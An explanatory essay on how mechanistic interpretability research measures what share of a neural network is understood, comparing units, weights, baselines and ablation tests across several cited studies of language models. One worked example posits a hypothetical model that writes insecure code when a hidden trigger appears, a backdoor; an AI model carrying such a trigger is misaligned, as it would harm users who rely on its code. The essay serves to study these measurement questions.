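# Choosing the unit for measuring how much of a neural network is understood

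## What a coverage figure consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the computation inside it. Researchers in the field would like to measure their progress with a coverage figure, the percentage of a network that counts as explained. Calculating this figure requires a unit, a weighting and a test of explanation, and the field has no standard way of choosing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the metrics of different methods as incompatible, which makes it hard to compare the methods or to measure progress.

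### How a language model works

Most current work deals with language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She ate an", a good model puts much of the probability on words like "apple" and very little on "banana".

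To get there, the model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what came before. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

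$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads add and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into one score per vocabulary token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

The parameters are the numbers in all these matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. A neuron is a single entry in the MLP's hidden layer, so it has one activation for each token in the input.

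Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 nats on that token. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01.

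Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations that they take to stand for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the tokens A B C A B, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. A second head, at the later B, uses this information to attend to C and raises C's score as the next token.

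Researchers check such stories by ablation: they remove or replace part of the computation and see what changes in the output. They can set the part's activations to zero, to their mean over some dataset, or to the values that the same part had on a different input. One common measure of the change is the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution $p$ and the altered one $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

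with $v$ running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

### The formula

Most coverage figures fit one template:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $i$ indexes the units, $w_i$ is the weight of unit $i$, and $e_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fully an explanation accounts for that unit.

Take an invented model with only three behaviours. It completes common phrases, it copies names from earlier in the text, and it writes insecure code when a hidden trigger appears. Suppose researchers have explained the phrases fully ($e = 1$), the copying halfway ($e = 0.5$) and the insecure code not at all ($e = 0$). With equal weights,

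$$C = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 0}{3} = 50\%$$

Now suppose that out of every hundred predictions the three behaviours account for 90, 9 and 1, and use those frequencies as weights:

$$C = \frac{90 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{100} = 94.5\%$$

An auditor who gives the insecure code eight times the weight of each of the other two behaviours gets $1.5/10$, or 15%. All three calculations use the same knowledge of the model.

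The figure would also be 94.5% if the units were a hundred individual predictions with equal weights, since 90 of them would be phrase completions. Equal weighting is little reassurance when the units are samples of ordinary text, because the sampling has already weighted each behaviour by how common it is.

Several familiar metrics are special cases. In Barez and colleagues' behavioural coverage, the units are prompts, the weights are equal, and $e_i$ is 1 if ablating the explained components changes performance on the prompt by at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction reproduces. Its units are activation vectors, each weighted by its squared distance from the average activation, so unusual activations count for more. Loss recovered, the share of the loss gap between a damaged model and the full one that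 an explanation closes, is also a special case.

A reconstruction can be worse than the average it is compared with, which makes $e_i$ negative, and some recovery ratios can exceed 1. Whoever computes the figure has to decide whether to clip these values and should report that choice.

### Five choices behind any figure

The template leaves five things open: the unit, its weight, the evaluation distribution, the baseline, and the test that makes something count as explained.

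The choice of unit determines what goes in the denominator and how finely it is divided. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of testing the same circuit. A researcher can keep every outgoing connection of each component that feeds the circuit, or keep only the connections that the search selected. The first option leaves more of the network running, so it can make a circuit look better than it is. A count of heads would also give the same result for "we explained this attention head" and "we explained these four connections out of it", although these are different claims.

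The weight given to each unit in a coverage figure reflects a judgement about its importance. Units can defensibly be weighted by frequency, contribution to the loss or potential harm, but these criteria can rank the same units in opposite orders.

The evaluation distribution is the collection of inputs over which coverage is averaged. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together across many prompts. Half of their main evaluation text came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical pages. Replacing the mathematical pages with chat transcripts could well change the share of explained prompts, even with the same model and neuron groups. Shilov and colleagues accept this and describe their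 coverage as a statement about what their procedure recovered on that distribution.

A baseline fixes what counts as zero per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores a circuit $C$ (a set of components here, not the coverage above) inside a model $M$ by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is average performance on a task, $m(C)$ is performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is performance with everything ablated. Leaving out the subtraction can flatter an explanation badly. On a task with two possible answers, a wrecked model still gets about half of them right by luck. If the intact model gets all of them right, the plain ratio of the two accuracies credits an empty explanation with 50%, while the formula above gives it zero.

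The score also depends on the values that ablation substitutes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known circuit, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's score changed with the kind of ablation, whether it targeted components or connections, and even the size of the dataset used to compute the mean values. A percentage is hard to interpret without its baseline and ablation method.

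### What counts as explained

The test is where most of the disagreement sits. People use "explained" for at least three standards.

Under the sufficiency standard, the explained part must reproduce the output without the rest of the network. The researcher tests this by ablating everything else and checking that the prediction stays the same. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the explained part and checks whether the prediction changes. Legibility requires that a person can say what the part computes.

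A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two attention heads each write the same answer into the residual stream, either may suffice alone, and neither is necessary while the other still works. In the induction circuit, the second head matters to the behaviour but cannot produce it alone, because it depends on information that the first head supplies.

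A sufficiency test can also succeed for an empty reason. Suppose a layer contributes nothing to some prediction. Then one can delete nearly all of it, keep any handful of neurons, and find the prediction intact. Shilov and colleagues guard against this with three requirements that a neuron group must meet on the same prompt and in the same set of layers:

- ablating the group moves the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7;
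- ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers also moves it by at least 0.7, so the layers matter to this prediction;
- ablating all of those neurons except the group moves it by at most 0.2.

In the second and third tests, they also leave a few "always on" neurons running that matter to a large share of prompts. The cut-offs are conventions, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. Even a group that passes accounts only for what certain layers contribute to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues say they use "explained" as shorthand for a partial explanation.

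None of these tests involves a person understanding anything. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, the model is given A B C D, some other tokens, then A B C, and has to produce D. An automated search deletes connections one at a time, keeping each deletion that does little harm. If 900 connections remain and still produce D, the circuit is sufficient, so $e_i = 1$ under the first standard. But nobody has said what any of the 900 connections carries, so $e_i$ is still 0 under the third standard. The entire network would also meet the first standard, for everything it does.

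Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the manual and automated ways of finding circuits. In their outline, only the manual method includes a step for interpreting each component's role; the automated method scores connections, selects some and tests the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, explicitly distinguishes faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects the computation the model really uses, from legibility, meaning that a researcher can inspect it, name it and notice when it misbehaves. Some researchers aim for both. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most parameters are zero, prune each model down to the part that performs a task, and check whether the remaining neurons match recognisable concepts.

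In principle, one can measure legibility by asking people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and taking the difference in their accuracy. Such studies are slow and expensive, and having a language model write the descriptions is an easier alternative. Shilov and colleagues did that for their neuron groups, but left the descriptions out of the coverage calculation because the labels might be wrong or too broad. Leaving them out seems right, though it means that their coverage figure reflects only the first two standards.

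The vocabulary makes all this harder to check. "Faithfulness" can mean sufficiency alone or sufficiency and necessity together. "Completeness" is worse:

- In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* it is a kind of necessity test: ablating the circuit should do about as much damage as ablating the whole model.
- *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) has a stricter version, in which one removes any subset of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full model, and the two must still behave alike.
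- *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) requires a complete circuit to contain every parameter that could affect the behaviour, including those that matter only after other parts are gone.
- For Barez and colleagues, completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, which is close to coverage itself.

### Candidate units

People who ask how much of a model is understood often have different denominators in mind, and sometimes the same person uses two. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the number of features that Anthropic, the company he runs, had found in a model with the billion or more concepts that he thinks even a small model may contain. Later he sets a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A catalogue of features could grow for years without increasing the share of problems detected, if the new features were unrelated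 to the problems.

In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants argue mostly in terms of loss, because one of them wants to know whether explanations account for the abilities that separate strong models from weak ones. Goodfire (2026), an interpretability company, instead splits a language model's weights into small pieces that each do part of the computation.

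| What is counted | Who would ask for it |
|---|---|
| Predictions (tokens or whole prompts) | Someone who wants to know how often an explanation applies to ordinary text |
| Nats of loss | A researcher asking how good a model the explanation would make by itself |
| Parameters | Someone trying to reverse-engineer the whole network, who needs to know what remains untouched |
| Components or features | The builder of a catalogue of a model's internal parts |
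| Tasks or capabilities | A developer who relies on the model for particular jobs |
| Behaviours that matter for safety | An auditor, regulator or safety team deciding whether to allow a release |

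## Counting tokens or prompts explained

Predictions are the easiest unit to count. A researcher samples inputs, runs the same pass/fail test on each one and divides the passes by the total:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the explanation passes on input } x_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so this is the earlier template with equal weights and no partial credit.

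The inputs can be tokens or prompts. A language model makes a prediction at every token of a text, so a 500-token article supplies 500 units, many of them related. Alternatively, the researcher can cut each text off at some point and test only the next prediction, so that each prompt is one unit. Sampling error is rarely a problem, and the definition of a pass affects the result far more. Three hundred independent prompts give a standard error of at most 3 percentage points, and at a coverage of 10%, nine million prompts reduce it to 0.01 percentage points.

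### Neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. Their search is a good example because they report the same count under many definitions.

They began with 10 million prompts and scored every neuron at the last token of each:

$$a = \left| h \,\frac{\partial \ln p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

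Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the token that the model thinks most likely to follow prompt $x$. The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of $\hat{y}$ changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation gives a rough estimate of how setting the neuron to zero would affect that log-probability. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so each prompt has a list of 150 neurons out of about 430,000. As a check, they looked for neurons that an earlier study had tied to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 known ones for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

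Shilov and colleagues then built a graph connecting neurons that appeared on the same lists. Some neurons appear on so many lists that they would connect to almost everything, so each connection is weighted by a z-score, which measures how far the pair's joint appearances exceed what their separate frequencies would predict. A connection required at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into densely connected groups. The researchers ran it at six resolution settings, which control how fine the groups are, and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which had made the lists on more than 20% of prompts, and dropped any group of more than 128 neurons.

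They tested the groups on another 10 million prompts, or 8,862,662 after removing duplicates. They used the three tests described earlier, requiring a KL divergence of at least 0.7 for the two ablations that should do damage and at most 0.2 for the one that should not. If the model was certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen from 1 to about 0.5, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 0.82.

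One group that passes is a set of six neurons in six layers that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", ablating these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Ablating all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four always-on neurons gave a median of 0.053.

### How the headline moves with the definition

Shilov and colleagues' headline is that their groups explain 10.3% of held-out prompts. Other definitions give other figures for the same model and largely the same groups:

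| What a prompt needs in order to count | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| One group of at most 128 neurons explains at least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| The same, but at least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| The same, but at least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, using only the best single resolution | 5.7% |
| At least 1 layer, with at most 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |
| At least 8 layers, with at most 16 neurons in the group | 2.5% |

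Pooling the resolutions raises the figure from 5.7% to 10.3%. Part of the gain is real, since a coarse setting can find groups that a fine one splits up. But some passes will be luck, because each prompt has many chances to pass. It counts if any group from any resolution passes on it, and Shilov and colleagues also try each group on different subsets of the layers it spans.

They measured the luck in a separate, smaller experiment, with groups from one million prompts. They took the groups that explained at least one prompt and swapped neurons between them within each layer, so that every group kept its size and its layers but lost its particular membership. The shuffled groups still explained 2.91% of prompts, against 9.94% for the real ones. Treating the shuffled result as the zero point gives

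$$\frac{9.94 - 2.91}{100 - 2.91} \approx 7.2\%$$

This correction may be slightly too strict. The neurons in a shuffled group still matter somewhere, so a few of the group's passes could be genuine.

The same experiment shows how much the figure depends on the search. With the same model, evaluation prompts and three tests, ranking neurons only by the size of their activations gave 2.72% coverage, slightly below the shuffled groups, while ranking them only by the derivative gave 6.31%. A low count can therefore mean that the search was poor, and Shilov and colleagues say that 10.3% is not an upper limit on what small groups of neurons could explain.

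### What a pass leaves out

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the 10.3% figure counts prompts with at least one layer explained. The published shares can be roughly converted to a finer unit, a single layer on a single prompt. If each prompt is credited with the largest number of layers that one group explains, the average credit is the sum, over $L = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, of the share of prompts with at least $L$ layers explained. These shares cannot increase with $L$, so the published values at $L = 1$, 4 and 12 put the average between 0.6 and 1.6 layers. That is 2% to 5% of the model's layers, compared with 10.3% of the prompts.

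Even in an explained layer, the explanation covers only the MLP, and the attention heads keep running in all three tests. One group helps the model copy a filename from earlier in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues suspect it works alongside induction heads but did not test this.

They also scored and ablated neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers at their own tokens, while others add them at the equals sign. The method can find the neurons that add, but not their link to the earlier ones. A prompt can therefore count as explained even when the explanation leaves out the earlier steps of the computation.

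### Counting groups instead of prompts

The same study illustrates the effect of changing the unit. At the best single resolution, 5,281 groups explained at least ten held-out prompts each. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort these groups into eight classes by function, then reported each class's share of the groups and its share of the prompts that these groups explain. The table lists the classes with the most explained prompts per group first.

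| Class | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |

The search found three times as many groups for topic (vocabulary about football or abstract algebra, for example) as for grammar, but the grammar groups explain five times as many prompts. Either category can therefore correctly be called the larger part of what the search found, depending on the unit. The counts differ because English needs few grammatical rules and uses them constantly, whereas there are many topics and most texts have nothing to do with any given one. On average, a grammar group explains about 16 times as many prompts as a topic group.

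The groups from this resolution explain at most 5.7% of held-out prompts, so neither column is a share of everything the model does. Grammar's 15.3% is under 0.9% of held-out prompts, and retrieval and computation, the class that includes arithmetic and factual recall, is under 0.2%. Some labels may also be wrong, so small differences between classes mean little.

### Replacing the neurons with features

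Researchers at Anthropic have published two prompt-level figures that look much higher. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream and is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The resulting "replacement model" uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. With a dictionary of 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

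Ameisen and colleagues measured this 50% only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to filter out what they call "boring" tokens. Their introduction gives the figure without mentioning this restriction, so it would be easy to misquote as a share of all predictions.

Ameisen and colleagues' figure also isn't comparable with Shilov and colleagues' 10.3%, because the tests differ as well as the models. Ameisen and colleagues' test is harder in that the replacement model uses none of the original MLPs and its errors can build up from layer to layer, but it is easier in that only the top token has to match. Suppose the original model gives a token 75% and the replacement gives it 40%, still more than any other token. The replacement would pass this test, but it would fail Shilov and colleagues' sufficiency test because the KL divergence is at least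 0.25.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The result reproduces the original's output exactly, whatever the prompt. Counting matches would now give 100% coverage however bad the transcoder was, so they score an attribution graph instead. This is a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output, in which the errors appear as nodes that nobody can interpret. A "replacement score" measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the input tokens through features alone. A "completeness score" gives more partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors.

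On one example prompt, the graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With an older kind of transcoder, which handles each layer separately, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. An analyst who counts a prompt as explained when its replacement score is above 0.5 would count this prompt with the newer method but not with the older one, although the completeness scores hardly differ.

Even a perfect score can leave the main part of the computation unexplained. When a text about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off at "Aunt", a model completes the name, probably with its induction heads. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the output. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because it takes the attention pattern as given.

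The other Anthropic figure relies on human judgment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This comes closer than any output match to what people mean by understanding, but it is a weak measure of coverage because the researchers chose the prompts themselves and set no fixed standard for satisfaction. They call the share hard to quantify precisely, and add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is best read as one skilled team's experience, since nobody could recompute it.

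### A high score without looking inside

A loose enough test can count a high share of tokens as explained without any knowledge of the network's internals. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared a small language model's predictions with simple statistics of its training data, a collection of synthetic children's stories. He used 378 rules, each based on up to seven preceding tokens. A rule keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each of these tokens, then predicts the next token from what followed that pattern in the training data and how often. For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same top token. They matched on 78% of about 22,000 tokens. A different measure of closeness gave 79%, and the figure was 68% on Wikipedia text.

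Nguyen calls his result a description and not an explanation, because one can tell which rule fits only after seeing the model's prediction. When he used one rule throughout, which looks up the longest recent stretch of text that also occurs in the training data, the share fell from about 78% to 56.7%. So about 21 points come from having 378 rules to choose from. Shilov and colleagues also match each prompt to the best of thousands of groups, but their tests at least intervene on the network, and they report what shuffled groups would score.

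### Easy predictions, near misses and rare behaviours

Every prediction counts equally, however trivial. Shilov and colleagues' examples include a group that turns "22" into "22nd" and one that helps work out that 799 is 17 times 47. A pass on either adds the same amount to the total.

This matters because so many predictions are trivial. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and measured the entropy of its next-token distribution at each of more than a million tokens:

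$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as the model spreads its probability over more tokens. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of the tokens, where a single candidate token had roughly 99.9% of the probability. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in two datasets of mathematical reasoning. Ordinary web text is probably less predictable than a model's own written reasoning, but it should show a similar pattern.

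The easy tokens in Wang and colleagues' data mostly finish words, code fragments or formulas. The uncertain ones include "however", "because" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. When Wang and colleagues trained the model further on mathematics, updating it on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens worked about as well as updating it on all of them. Using only the other 80% worked much worse. Explaining only that 80% would give 80% coverage by token count but might leave almost all of the model's reasoning unexplained.

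Ameisen and colleagues' filter is one remedy, but it also removes every prediction the model gets wrong, including any confident mistakes, which an auditor might care about most. Reporting the pass rate separately for each band of entropy would discard less information. Weighting predictions by their loss is another option, but it has its own problems.

A cut-off also doesn't show how close a failure came to passing. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts where the "an" group passes the sufficiency test and kept different subsets of its six neurons. With none of them, the mean KL divergence was 4.56. Keeping one neuron in layer 14 cut it by 85%, to 0.68, which still fails the test. Adding a second neuron, from layer 5, cut it to 0.07, which passes comfortably. A researcher who had found only the first neuron would have scored zero on these prompts, the same as one who had found nothing.

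The necessity test can also mislead if neurons are removed only one at a time. Removing any one of the six neurons left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07 because the others compensated, so testing them singly would have suggested that none of them mattered. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In the group that copies filenames, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

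Finally, the search favours common behaviours. The graph connects two neurons only if they appear together at least five times, so a behaviour that occurs fewer than five times in 10 million prompts cannot create a connection by itself, however simple its mechanism. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily and that its results are sensitive to the data used to build the graph. They added about half a million prompts to the discovery set to target behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, but this helps only with behaviours that someone has thought of.

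A held-out set does not correct for this. Coverage was 10.21% on the prompts Shilov and colleagues used to find the groups and 10.28% on the held-out ones, so the groups carry over to new text of the same kind. But both sets come from the same mix of sources, so a behaviour missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

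## Weighting by loss and converting it into training compute

A count of explained predictions gives "22nd" the same credit as a step in a proof. Measuring coverage in nats of loss instead weights each prediction by how much the model gains on it over some less informed alternative. The usual statistic is loss recovered:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

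Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the loss after researchers replace some or all of the network with their explanation, and $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the baseline. If these losses are 3, 4 and 8 nats respectively, loss recovered is 4/5, or 80%.

The ratio fits the general coverage template, with tokens as the units. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, the weight and the credit are

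$$w_t = \ell_{\text{base},t} - \ell_{\text{model},t}, \qquad e_t = \frac{\ell_{\text{base},t} - \ell_{\text{expl},t}}{w_t}$$

A token's weight is therefore the baseline's loss on it minus the model's loss, in nats. The weight is negative when the model does worse than the baseline, which can happen when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token.

### How the baseline sets the weights

Loss weighting can favour easy tokens, even though hard tokens have the highest loss, because a token's weight is the reduction in loss from a baseline. The easiest tokens weigh the most when the baseline is a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of $\ln 50{,}277 = 10.825$ nats on every token. A model that is certain of the right token reduces the loss by all 10.825 nats, while a model that gives the right token a probability of 10% reduces it by only 8.5 nats.

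Other baselines spread the weight differently. A unigram model gives every token its overall frequency in text, whatever came before. A bigram model uses the frequency with which a token follows the one just before it. Take three invented predictions, in which a language model gives "usetts" 99.9% after "Massach", "the" 50% after "in", and "because" 10% in the middle of an argument. Suppose the unigram model gives these tokens 0.001%, 5% and 0.1%, and the bigram model gives them 99%, 25% and 0.2%. Their shares of the total weight are then:

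| Next token | Uniform baseline | Unigram baseline | Bigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "usetts" | 36.7% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| "the" | 34.4% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| "because" | 28.9% | 25.0% | 84.8% |

Finishing "Massachusetts" is a trivial prediction, yet it gets most of the weight under the unigram baseline because the token is very rare overall and nearly certain in context. The bigram model already predicts the token well from the one before it, so there is almost no loss left to reduce against that baseline. The strongest available baseline is therefore the best choice for a loss-based figure meant to reflect reasoning more than spelling.

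Interpretability researchers more often use an ablated copy of the network as the baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to zeroing the residual stream for this purpose. The damage is so great that even a very poor explanation recovers most of the gap. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats and an explanation brings it to 3:

| Baseline (invented values) | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
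|---|---|---|
| Residual stream set to zero | 13 nats | 91% |
| Bigram model | 5 nats | 67% |
| Small trained language model | 3.5 nats | 33% |

With a slightly better small model, at 2.9 nats, the figure would be negative. All of these describe the same explanation, and one can convert between them with

$$1 - R_2 = (1 - R_1)\,\frac{L_{\text{base},1} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{base},2} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

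The conversion needs the raw losses, so a researcher who publishes only the percentage prevents everyone else from changing the baseline.

Where the researcher intervenes in the network also matters. Zeroing the residual stream at one layer destroys everything the earlier layers computed, whereas removing one attention layer may barely change the loss. If the first raises the loss by 11 nats and the second by 0.1 nats, explanations that recover 90% of each increase still leave the loss 1.1 nats and 0.01 nats higher, respectively. The remaining increase is much smaller for the attention layer because there was much less to explain.

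### Word counts and the precision scale

An n-gram model works like the bigram model but can use the last few words instead of only one. It is a table of counts that a personal computer can compile without training a network. With sequences of up to three or four words, this table closes most of the loss gap between an untrained network and a large modern language model. By this measure, someone who has noticed only that the large model tracks short word sequences has explained most of it. Yet the table has a higher loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and even much smaller transformers.

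Finding the n-grams inside the network would not make the share of loss recovered a good measure of understanding. Researchers could locate circuits that store common word sequences, show by ablation that the model uses them, and describe each one correctly. They would then have a real mechanistic explanation that recovers a high share of the loss, but it would cover only the part of the model that a table of counts can reproduce. Nguyen's n-gram rules raised a similar worry when the unit was the top token.

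Demanding 100% is no better, because some of what a network does is memorisation, and some is noise from the random order of its training data or from its approximation of one function by another. A model with spare parameters can store individual training examples, each of which lowers the training loss a little. Testing on new text excludes most of these, but not all, because fans may quote the same obscure novel on dozens of websites, some in the training data and some in the test data. A circuit for one such quotation lowers the test loss, but hardly anyone needs to understand it.

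So an explanation needs a stated level of precision, somewhere between word counts and noise. One way to state it is to compare the explanation with degraded versions of the model. The researcher

1. collects a series of versions that runs from an untrained network to the full model, for which checkpoints saved during training are the obvious choice;
2. finds the version whose loss equals the loss that the explanation reaches;
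3. repeats the interpretability experiment on that version.

If the experiment finds the same circuit in the degraded model, the explanation may describe only what the weaker model could already do. An n-gram explanation would match a very early checkpoint, which probably can't do arithmetic or follow an argument. The explanation's high percentage is therefore not evidence that it explains how the full model does these things.

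Running the experiment twice takes a lot of compute, and developers often keep their checkpoints private. Still, the comparison makes the loss more meaningful than a percentage alone, because it identifies a particular weaker model that performs equally well on average.

### The argument for 99 per cent

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, from December 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda debated how high a share would be high enough with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Nanda defended the field, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris were more sceptical. Their argument doesn't depend on the models they discuss, which are now old.

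The participants began with induction heads. One estimate was that "they do induction" accounts for less than 1% of what is going on in these heads. The participants then considered a more concrete test, which replaces the head with a short program that does only strict induction and uses the mean-ablated head as the baseline. The guess rose to 10–20% of the loss recovered. In the next message, this was judged about right given results from causal scrubbing, a method that swaps in activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Both numbers were offhand estimates, and they differ by a factor of ten or more because the participants had changed the unit.

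Nanda's best example of an explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 model. The head does copy suppression, which means it lowers a word's score when the model is about to repeat that word from earlier in the text. By Nanda's account, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing recovered 77% of the loss on the full range of text when they restricted the head to copy suppression. The share fell to 30–40% when they also restricted the head's query (the vector that determines which earlier tokens it attends to) to the directions they thought mattered.

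The same researchers also looked at cases where the head helped most. Nanda believed they sampled from the top 5% and, after filtering out the obvious copy suppression, found mostly variants of it, such as cases where the tokeniser had split a word differently. The explanation looked nearly complete to a person reading examples, but the stricter loss test left more than half of the head's effect unexplained. Examples are good at showing what kind of thing a component does but much worse at showing whether a description gets the amounts right, which affects the loss.

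The sceptics objected that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that the required standard might be closer to "many nines of reliability". Greenblatt argued for about 99%. GPT-2 Small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over mean ablation. On web text, with a unigram or bigram baseline, an explanation that recovers less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% may therefore cover only abilities that weaker models share, and those models were not the ones that raised safety concerns. Greenblatt described the calculation as rough and said he should check the numbers.

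Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. The reply was that this only rescales the old metric, which follows from the conversion formula above. If GPT-2 already closed 80% of the gap, an explanation at 98% on the old scale would score 90% on the new one, and an explanation at 90% would score 50%. The new scale is easier to read, but it doesn't change how good an explanation has to be.

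His stronger reply was that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He thought this might also be true of most of the overall difference between the two models, though he called that more speculative. His evidence was a study of much smaller models in which, as he remembered it, the larger ones predicted more tokens with almost zero loss.

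If the gap between the bigram baseline and GPT-4 is 3 nats, 2% of it is 0.06 nats per token. This could mean that the weaker model gives every correct token a probability about 6% lower than GPT-4 does. It could also mean that the two models agree on 49 tokens out of 50 and that the weaker model's probability is 95% lower on the remaining one. In the first case, no single prediction matters much. In the second, an explanation could account for much of the difference between the models by covering only that 2% of tokens, and a researcher who knew which tokens they were would do better to test them directly.

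Nanda's point is a persuasive objection to a universal 99% threshold, but it doesn't support loss recovered as a metric. If the important differences are in a few places, an explanation that recovers 97% of the loss may include them while one that recovers 99.5% may miss them, and the average loss doesn't show this.

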